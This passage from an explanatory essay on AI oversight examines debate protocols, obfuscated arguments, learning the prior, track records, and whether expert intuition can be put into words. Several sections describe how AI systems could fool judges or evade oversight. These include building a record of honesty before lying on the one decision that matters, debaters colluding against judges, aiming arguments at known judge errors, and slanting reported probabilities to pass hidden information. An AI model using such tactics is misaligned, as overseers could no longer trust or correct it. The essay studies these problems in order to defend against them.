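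Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard, because nobody knows *all* the effects of a plan made by people either. A council that approves a barrier designed by people can't foresee everything the barrier will do to the harbour. It accepts this partly because it doesn't expect the designers to be hiding a disaster in the drawings. Yudkowsky himself says that people couldn't guarantee the effects of a plan from a human who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them. His argument is therefore strongest when the system offering the plan is hostile.

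Debate is meant to handle omissions, since the second system can win by telling the judge what the first one left out. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once AI systems are capable enough to reason about each other's code and cooperate against the people who set them up as opponents. His objection would apply even if every good plan had a short justification that a judge could check, because neither system would be trying to expose the bad plans.

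The owner of the air conditioner can also switch it on and feel the air. People rely on this kind of test all the time with things they don't understand. Yudkowsky rules it out for the most dangerous systems because he thinks a failed first attempt would leave nobody to make a second. The council is less constrained. It can test a scale model of the barrier in a wave tank, and engineers can learn from the failures, but it can't test how the barrier will affect the city before paying for the real one.

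## The case for trusting judgement without checking every step

A patient who agrees to an operation usually can't follow the surgeon's reasoning, but most people would still call the decision sensible. Defenders and critics of debate mostly argue about whether a judge can check a decision step by step. A third position is that many decisions have no short, checkable justification, but a judge can still have good grounds to accept them. Its supporters cite different grounds, and a dishonest source could exploit each of them in a different way.

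### Small judgements that nobody explains

Even the strictest debate ends in a step that nobody justifies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, like other theorists of debate, treat the judge as an oracle, so their theory doesn't depend on how the judge reaches an answer. For example, a councillor can tell which of two soil samples is softer by pressing a thumb into each, and a debate can end there even if the councillor can't explain how the test works.

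Optimists about debate can accept this, because a step counts as checkable if the judge gets it right. The idea is more controversial if the council lets an engineer be the judge. A councillor needed 75 simpler claims to follow the original three about the filled-in river channel, but a debate in front of another engineer could stop at those three. This makes the debate much shorter, but the council has to trust the engineer who judges it.

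The small judgements must be right on the questions that debaters ask, which is harder than being right on most questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Suppose a debate about the barrier could end on any of a million questions, and the judge is wrong about 1,000 of them. The judge would get a randomly chosen question wrong one time in a thousand, but a debater trained to win might learn to end on one of the 1,000 every time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts a similar problem when people review research by AI systems, with mistakes concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. This can happen without the systems intending to deceive anyone, because training rewards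 whatever the reviewers approve.

The post's remedy is to let the opponent overrule some of the judge's answers. Alice argues for a claim, and her opponent Bob picks a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, and can change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when the errors are in the worst possible places.

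It is unclear which questions the fraction should be measured over. A judge who rarely errs on the questions people normally answer may err constantly on the strange ones that trained debaters come up with. One commenter also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers relevant to Alice's claim, which would stop her from establishing it even if it were true. Another asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. Someone replied by suggesting a comparison between the judge and larger teams of experts who take more time. This would miss any errors that the experts share with the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

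### Many weak reasons instead of one chain

Haack, in *From the Chain to the Cable*, quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who preferred to think of reasoning as a cable rather than a chain. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable's fibres can be very slender if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. The theologian John Henry Newman similarly wrote in *Informal Inference*, part of an 1870 book, that people become certain of concrete matters by accumulating independent probabilities "too subtle and circuitous to be convertible into syllogisms".

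*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways of making decisions. *Sequence thinking* relies on a single model of the form "if A, B, C and so on are all true, do X". *Cluster thinking* considers the decision from several perspectives, works out which option each one supports, and weighs the results. A very uncertain perspective gets little weight, however high the stakes would be if it were right.

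Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research toward space colonisation. His sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, to allow for weak evidence and a poorly run organisation. He cuts the estimate for space by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. He still chooses space if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines, and a guess about the value of future civilisations can easily be that high. A cluster thinker treats the estimate as one weak point in favour of space, and chooses the vaccines because expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the history of similar charities all favour them.

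A judge can check weak reasons one at a time, and a mistake in one does little harm. In *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong*, Sinick gives six arguments that majoring in a quantitative subject raises earnings, including that software engineers are well paid and that the claim is conventional wisdom. If each argument had an independent 50% chance of failing, all six would fail only about 1.6% of the time. Sinick is only about 90% confident in the claim, partly because the counterarguments overlap.

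The most serious problem for this approach is that the arguments can share a weakness. If there is a 20% chance that a single mistake undermines all six, the chance that they all fail rises to about 21%, and adding a seventh argument with the same weakness hardly helps. Sinick imagines an investor who likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector and impressive people are joining it, but a bubble explains all three. The council could make the same mistake if insurers, engineers and a neighbouring city all favour barriers because they read the same sea-level forecast.

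In the comments on the GiveWell post, Karnofsky conceded that his simplified model assumed the perspectives were independent, which "isn't right" and exaggerates how much each extra one adds. He thought the best solution was to track how much they depend on each other. That is hard to do in a debate too, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

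Robert Wiblin, another commenter, asked what would happen if the universe turned out to be 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. The case for space colonisation would be far stronger, but a cluster thinker who had already given it the highest rating for importance would make the same decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but in the cases where the most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing, among other examples, that a drunk person with an argument for jumping from a height should distrust it however much good it promises.

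The weights are still a matter of judgement, so people can abuse them. Helen Toner pointed out that cluster thinking looks a lot like rationalisation, in which someone who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes one for the other. An AI system trained to please a council that already wants the barrier could give fifty true but weak reasons to build it and leave out fifty against. A second system could supply the missing reasons, but if both systems learned from the same data, they may miss the same reasons.

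### Checking how the judgement was learned

Barnes and Christiano suggested two solutions after their debate experiments, one of which was to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data. Christiano's proposal for this is *learning the prior*. A prior is what someone finds plausible before seeing the evidence.

Barnes explains the proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with an example about dogs. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow. An AI system could learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that a photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. The rules fit the photos equally well, but the second fails when a husky is standing on grass. People find the first rule far more plausible, and the method uses that judgement.

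1. A computer searches for the best written instructions, z, for labelling the photos. It scores each candidate by log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second measures how likely someone following them would be to give each known photo x its correct label y.
2. People use the winning instructions to label some photos from a new set.
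3. A model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest.

People can't read every candidate, so models that imitate their judgements do most of the scoring in the first step.

With this method, the judge checks the lessons instead of every conclusion drawn from them. For the flood barrier, the known cases might be old building sites with records of how the ground settled. The search might find the rule that clay in a filled-in channel settles more than expected from its samples. Councillors could consider whether this rule is plausible and use the records to check how well it had predicted settlement. A tested rule would then support the engineer's bad feeling about the east side.

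The method only works if people can understand what the system has learned. Barnes notes that describing dog breeds in words is probably much harder than teaching them with examples, and that it is even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding. Debate might help people find their way through a very long text. The learned information could instead take the form of a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But someone could label the snow detector "husky detector", and the notes would fit the old photos just as well. Barnes hopes people would notice when the detector responded without any sign of ears or a tail, but calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

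Testing on random questions also doesn't rule out deliberate betrayal. If the final model gives a disastrous answer to one question in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random questions will miss it about 90% of the time.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that learning should be central to the theory of scalable oversight. They think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from raw computing power. They study how two debaters learn to give correct answers without knowing in advance which arguments the judge will accept. After each debate, the debaters see the verdict but never the true answer, so nothing corrects a wrong answer that keeps winning. The paper doesn't offer a way to audit what an AI system has learned about the world.

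In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and a particular wrong answer wins unless the second debater challenges it. Suppose each debater tries to minimise its worst-case losses. The second debater's worst case is an opponent with an unbeatable argument, against whom every reply loses, so it has no reason to prefer one reply to another and may simply agree. The first debater then has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and keeping it forever. If the second debater instead tries to minimise only the losses it could have avoided, it challenges the wrong answer, and the first debater gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

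Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which, even with this better goal, opposing debaters may get half their answers wrong, however long they continue, while two debaters who work together get at most one wrong. This assumes that the two cooperate to find the truth, whereas Yudkowsky worried that capable systems would cooperate against the people judging them.

Even if a system learns from a judge's verdicts in a perfectly sensible way, it may end up wrong far more often than the judge. Let d be the largest number of wrong answers that the best cooperating pair might give if the judge were always right. If the judge gets k debates wrong, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to k times d. By contrast, if a learner sees the true answers except for k false ones, those k lead to little more than k mistakes in the long run.

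### Relying on a track record

Patients choose a surgeon partly by how earlier patients fared, and that record can completely replace an argument for the surgeon's decisions. A surgeon whose patients recover is a better choice than one whose patients don't, even if only the second can explain their decisions.

It takes a long record to rule out rare disasters. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3%, because about one in twenty surgeons with that rate would have no deaths in 100 operations. To rule out a death rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the surgeon would need about 30,000 operations without a death. An AI system that answers thousands of questions a day could build a record that long within weeks, if the questions are similar and the outcomes arrive quickly. But the outcomes of many forecasts take too long to arrive, and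 experience makes experts reliable only in some kinds of work.

A good record in one field may also mean little in another. Sinick gave some weight to Roger Penrose's views on consciousness because Penrose was one of the greatest physicists of his time. A commenter objected that Penrose had no record of being right in unrelated fields, so his views on neuroscience should count for no more than a graduate student's. The AI system that recommends the barrier may have predicted tides well for years, but that is little evidence that it can predict whether the port will move.

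Sources can also manipulate their records. A surgeon can improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, and an AI system can raise its user satisfaction ratings by flattering people. A system with hidden aims could be honest for years while little is at stake, building the same record as an honest system, and then lie about the one decision that matters to those aims.

One defence is to make tests look exactly like real cases, so that the system can't tell when lying is safe. The council could do this for boreholes by asking the system to predict results for samples the council has already tested in secret. It would be much harder to create a convincing test version of the decision to build the barrier.

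## Can a long argument be trusted when only part of it is read?

Optimists think a judge can trust a huge argument after reading one path through it, because a debater who wants to win will direct the judge to any flaw. Barnes and colleagues found a problem with this in 2019. Under their rules, the judge treated an argument as correct if the other side couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a very large, slightly wrong argument, even when the honest debater knew it contained a mistake somewhere. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

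### A number with hidden factors

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody is known to have found the two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors.

Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X and splits her claim in two: no factor lies below X, and none lies above it. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could repeat the question on smaller ranges and factor the number in about a thousand rounds. Since he can't, he has to guess, and he guesses again each time Alice splits the range. The debate almost certainly ends on a range that contains no factor, so Alice wins.

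Alice can also make Bob's complaint about his own argument, which is a proof that the test works. She can say that one of its steps must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who vouches for it and another who insists there is a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and almost every step in Alice's is too.

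Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is meaningful evidence, while his failure to find a factor isn't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests another defence, in which Bob sets Alice related problems whose solutions he has planted. Here he could multiply two primes of his choosing and ask her which range contains a factor. If she can't say, the judge has little reason to trust her confident claims about ranges. According to the post, this should work for some types of question and fail for others.

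### A recipe for any subject

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for building obfuscated arguments.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it's true.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
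4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that the ground on the east side of the harbour can carry the flood barrier. She says that an ice sheet once pressed on the clay there, and that clay pressed by ice is strong enough. The engineer is sure that the ground is too weak, but may not know whether the ice ever reached the harbour. In that case, the engineer can't tell whether Alice is wrong about the ice or about the strength of the clay.

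The recipe works exactly in formal logic. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement as likely to be true as false. Alice claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the implication is false. If A is false, the implication is true, because in logic a false premise implies anything. So exactly one of her claims is false, and Bob can only guess which. If she splits both in the same way, she has four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, of which only one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

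### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people. The debaters were their collaborators and paid contractors, and the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. (It doesn't, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.)

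The researchers hired laypeople online as judges. Many of the early judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers began to screen candidates. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement was meant to keep the debates hard.

As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to each physics question they had been studying. When the argument was first being split, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except by reading every claim.

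The honest arguments looked much the same, because the debaters had to build them from claims simple enough for the judge. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached something a judge could check. Its author expected to lose if the debate turned to one claim in the middle, and would have had to rebuild that part to account for all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air. In two other honest arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement at the end points was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true, a difference that a judge who knows little physics can hardly detect.

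Honest debaters often have to give arguments that differ from their real reasons, so rejecting such arguments doesn't help. Many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step, so distrusting arguments of that kind doesn't help either.

This evidence consists of worked examples, with no measured error rate, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since become more open to the problem being less general. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said that the recipe may not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

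Amplification has an equivalent problem. A person can split a question into subquestions that the AI system can't answer correctly, and nobody can reliably tell the resulting tree of answers from a good one without working through the whole tree.

### Long chains and independent support

A judge who can't rely on the debaters to find the flaw could check steps at random. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, 20 checks have a 2% chance of finding it, and the judge would need 500 for an even chance. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need a complicated debate. Each debater can instead write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for flaws in it.

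This falls far short of the original hope. Perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the full argument was astronomically long, but with realistic debaters the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. These are, roughly, problems for which someone can write out a proof of reasonable length and a randomised program can check it in reasonable time.

Small doubts also add up in a long chain. If an argument needs all of its 200 steps, and each is independently 99.5% likely to be true, the whole argument holds only 37% of the time. With 400 steps it holds 13% of the time. Compare this with eleven independent considerations, each of which points the right way only 70% of the time. A majority of them is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 21 is right 97% of the time. Each consideration is much shakier than any step in the chain, yet the conclusion is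 much safer. (This depends on their independence: if the errors coincide in the worst possible way, the majority of eleven is right only 45% of the time.)

### Debate without having to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only has to say how likely each claim is. They first published it in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. It works like this:

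1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that they agree.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice can say that Bob's earlier probability for the main claim was too high or too low. She gains if his new probabilities imply the same, and loses if they imply the opposite.
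4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. The stakes rise each round.
5. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named.

Suppose Alice tries the RSA-2048 trick and splits the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges, claiming that each one is empty. Exactly one range contains the factor, so Bob can consistently say that each claim is 99% likely to be true and that there is no chance they are all true. To beat him, Alice has to find a range where his estimate is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random, it is almost certainly empty, and his 99% is off by one percentage point. If she splits that range into 100 again, his next estimates can be off by as little as a hundredth of a point, so Bob wins without finding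 the false claim.

A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Suppose she has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is false, and that each step is 99% likely to be true. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever one she picks, she can only show that his estimate for that step was off by one percentage point.

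He can't do this if her argument has much more support than it needs. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when a simple majority would be enough. To deny the conclusion consistently, Bob has to say that the supporting papers are, on average, at least 25% likely to be wrong. Alice picks the one he doubts most, the judge finds that it is sound, and Bob's estimate for that paper is off by at least 25 percentage points.

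The formal condition is called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be related in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ is better. The two-thirds majority has a ρ of 4, and an argument that needs all of its n steps has a ρ of n. If ε is 0.5%, the conclusion about the papers is wrong at most 2% of the time, but the limit for the chain of 200 steps is 100%, which gives no assurance.

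Without a stable argument, an honest Alice may lose, but an honest Bob can still beat false answers. A developer can make an argument stable by replacing each judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the guarantee against false answers can fail if the evidence isn't independent, because the vote may then favour a false answer and the protocol doesn't check for independence.

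The proof shows that a good Bob exists who needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, if she uses few subclaims per round. But the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

The one attempt to train this kind of debate from start to finish failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions about long passages of text, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. The small models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the strategies that training produces, rather than the models' size, but this is hard to establish with a model of about a billion parameters. Before any training,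 the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability.

### What the debaters have to know

In a comment on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving listed three requirements for the protocol to work. The argument must be stable, it must be compact, and the prover must know the correct answers to the claims it makes. He included the third because a mathematical trick can rewrite almost any problem to have a lot of independent evidence. The rewritten argument would be stable, but no debater could work out what the evidence showed.

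Irving also accepted that Alice and Bob need similar abilities. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to argue in ways that Bob can't counter.

Barnes admired the mathematics but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. The stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, so her original examples remain unsolved. She would like a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters understand it well enough that they would have spotted a flaw. The proof that the primality test works is one such argument, since mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, whereas nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor.

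She added that stability and compactness trade off. An argument with three necessary steps is fragile because one error ruins it, but a judge can check all three.

### A simpler protocol, and a limit

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few wrong answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process until the judge settles the last one. Bob doesn't have to know which answers are false.

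Suppose Alice's argument has three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim and so 970,299 end points. If she claims a two-thirds majority at every level, a false answer has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of losing a single debate. Over 200 debates, it would go uncaught at most about 4% of the time. If every subclaim has to be true, a single debate may catch a false answer only once in 970,299 tries. Claiming a bare majority also makes errors hard to catch. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper overturns the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

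The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate by giving a guarantee for each question, rather than catching lies on average over many questions. And while Bob's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on how Alice plays, honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box. Such protocols therefore can't handle arguments with many necessary steps. Li and colleagues find this restriction natural, since they think people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step and fails if one judgement is wrong.

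A protocol can do more when it isn't limited to a black box, as in mathematics. Suppose someone multiplies two large tables of numbers and gets one entry wrong. Checking a few random entries would probably miss the mistake. But a reviewer can use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s. If the product is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time, so five such tests miss the error at most once in 32 tries. The test works because arithmetic lets a single error show up in many different combinations. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do something similar with human judgement.

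### Checks that go wrong, and true reports that mislead

All these theorems assume that the judge gets the final check right. The bounds from Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) allow for reviewer mistakes. Each passed check adds a certain amount of evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the total crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The limit on accepting false claims holds however the AI system adapts its answers, even if the rounds aren't independent, but it requires an upper limit on how often the reviewer carries out a check incorrectly.

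Checking every part of a fragile argument doesn't make the verdict reliable, because the checks themselves can be wrong. If the organizer checks all 300 scheduling requirements and gets each check right 98% of the time, a schedule with no conflicts is guaranteed only a 0.2% chance of passing. To raise that to 90%, the organizer would need to get 99.965% of checks right. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time also has less time for each check as the number of checks grows. Smaller checks can still be worthwhile if they are much easier. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, five random tests of a matrix product meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same effort doesn't. The example assumes how demanding each task is for a person and doesn't measure it.

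*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, also from September 2026, shows how a debater can influence the judge with reports that pass every check. A debater who reports many probabilities has some leeway in each, because nobody can distinguish 50% from 51% with a few samples. By leaning slightly one way each time, the debater can tell the judge something about a matter that isn't under debate. In the paper's model, doubling the lean quadruples the information conveyed, and doubling the number of rounds can double it. Small leans don't affect who wins. A debate about the harbour's ground could leave the council with an impression of the port's future that nobody had tested. The proposed remedy is to check for leans that persist over many rounds. This takes the judge extra work and reduces the leeway but doesn't remove it.

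### Which decisions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable when people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in science and law. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. If thirty of forty good trials agree, one bad trial hardly matters. But someone has to decide which trials are good enough. The review planned in the post includes only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks. If that rule is a mistake, the result may change completely, however many trials agree. So an argument can be stable against errors in individual pieces of evidence and still depend on a single choice about which evidence to count.

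Laws are a harder case. The same post describes how Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, wrote bills containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without noticing. To trust a bill, a legislature needs to know that no clause does this, and it can't learn that by reading a few clauses at random. A rival drafter as skilled as Moses could probably find such a phrase, as the optimists argue. But the rival can't help if the danger comes from an interaction between clauses that neither drafter can foresee.

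The case for the flood barrier includes both types of claim. The estimate of past sea levels may come from many tide gauges, so an error in one changes little. But the barrier keeps the water out only if every gate closes. Engineers can add a second gate behind each one, so that a single failure does no harm. The council can sometimes back up evidence in the same way, for example by hiring another firm to drill its own boreholes.

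Stability also depends on how close the decision is. If the barrier would prevent three times as much damage as it costs, the council can get several estimates wrong and still be right to build. If it would prevent only 2% more than it costs, almost any error could reverse the answer. Debate would struggle to settle such a close decision, but the council would lose little by choosing wrongly, since the two options are worth nearly the same. The loss could be large, however, in decisions where one overlooked fault could cause a disaster.

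The case for building depends on all six of its claims, but six are few enough to examine one by one. Finding stable support for each claim is harder, especially when the best evidence is an engineer's feeling about the east side.

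## Can expert intuition be put into words?

Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers doubted that experts can put much of what they know into words. If they were right, the council would have nothing to check in the engineer's feeling about the east side. Psychologists have tested such doubts by writing down what skilled people seem to do, then seeing whether a novice or a formula can do it too.

### A minute of instruction

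Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching so they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. A professional chick sexer opens the chick's vent, looks at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and sorts up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim they often have no idea how they decide.

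In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) examined whether a chick sexer's intuition could be put into words. Biederman had studied a published set of vent pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the circled bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of this difference, and he agreed that it was the right one.

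They then showed 18 pictures, nine of each sex, to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bump and what shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The others saw the pictures twice without the sheet and did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals, who had worked full time for 24 years on average, classified 72% of the same pictures correctly.

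The instructed novices also started to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from .21 before the novices read the sheet to .82 afterwards. This suggests, more strongly than the accuracy figures do, that the sheet captured something the professionals use.

This doesn't show that a minute of reading can replace 24 years of work. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types of chick, and they were hard to read. In one, a female's concave bump looked convex, and all five professionals called it male. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze the bump and watch how it changes, but the novices hadn't learned to handle a chick.

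The sheet also left out much of the skill that hatcheries pay for. The professionals estimated they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, then years to learn the rare types, in which the shape of the bump may not be apparent. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each error. A sexer with 95% accuracy would lose 80 cents on every hundred chicks, while one with 99% would earn 64 cents. So an outsider who has read the sheet can check most of a sexer's verdicts, but may not be able to check the unusual ones, where errors are most likely.

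### Asking about particular cases

Experts' first answers are a poor guide to how much they can explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they did it. The researchers then asked them about specific infants and assembled a set of cues and patterns from their answers. Some of these hadn't appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After checking the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers used them to train new staff.

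The nurses had clearly left out a great deal, but the study doesn't show what share of their knowledge the researchers recovered. The researchers would still have missed any cue that no incident brought to mind. The result does suggest that when the engineer says "it feels like an earlier job", the council could ask what the samples looked like on that job, what happened to the ground, and which of the new samples look similar.

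Klein also devised a method, the premortem, for drawing out doubts about a plan. Members of a project team imagine that the plan has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Everyone then reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. An engineer who wouldn't interrupt a presentation to voice a vague worry might write "the east gate jammed because the ground settled", which the council can investigate.

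### Simple rules that beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

Later evidence also favours formulas over human judges, but less one-sidedly. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the human judges did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference.

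Such a formula can be very crude. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that people can often just put each measurement on a common scale and add them up. Suppose one applicant to a graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while another has 680 and 3.7. Test scores average 650 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant gets 1.33 − 0.8 = 0.53 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the formula favours the second.

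Dawes compared several ways of making predictions in five studies. One was a formula fitted to each judge's past judgements so that it imitated the judge. Another gave the measurements random weights but made each one count in the right direction. The numbers below are correlations between the predictions and the true outcome, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

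| What people predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

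The formulas that imitated the judges beat the judges. Such a formula misses anything subtle in how a judge combines the evidence, but it also removes the inconsistency of a judge who would rate the same file differently on another day. In these tasks, removing that inconsistency helped more than losing any subtlety hurt.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

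These studies count against the view that the most valuable part of expertise is the part nobody can state. People could list what mattered, but their unstated way of combining it made the predictions worse. In most of the tasks, though, even the best predictions were poor, so the results don't carry over to a chick sexer with 99% accuracy. Someone also still had to look down the microscope and recognise the features.

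### Why a good rule isn't yet a reason

Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her based on "mere numbers", without an interview. She asked how they could possibly tell what she was like. Dawes's answer was that they couldn't, even with an interview.

His reply defends the department's use of a formula, but it doesn't show that this applicant would have done badly. In the study of faculty ratings, the equally weighted score correlated .48 with the ratings students later received. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a formula that accurate picks the better of two randomly chosen students about 66% of the time. The admissions committee's correlation of .19, which came from only 23 students, corresponds to about 56%. A department that wants good students should prefer the formula, even though it will get about a third of such comparisons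 wrong.

The formula's record is therefore a reason to adopt it as a policy. To justify a decision about one person, someone also has to argue that this person is like the people in the record. The applicant might have earned her low grades during a year of illness, which the formula doesn't account for. The other side could point this out in a debate.

But an opponent who can find something special about any case could talk a judge out of a good rule every time. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. He also warns that when a school admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have turned out to be just as talented if anyone had looked.

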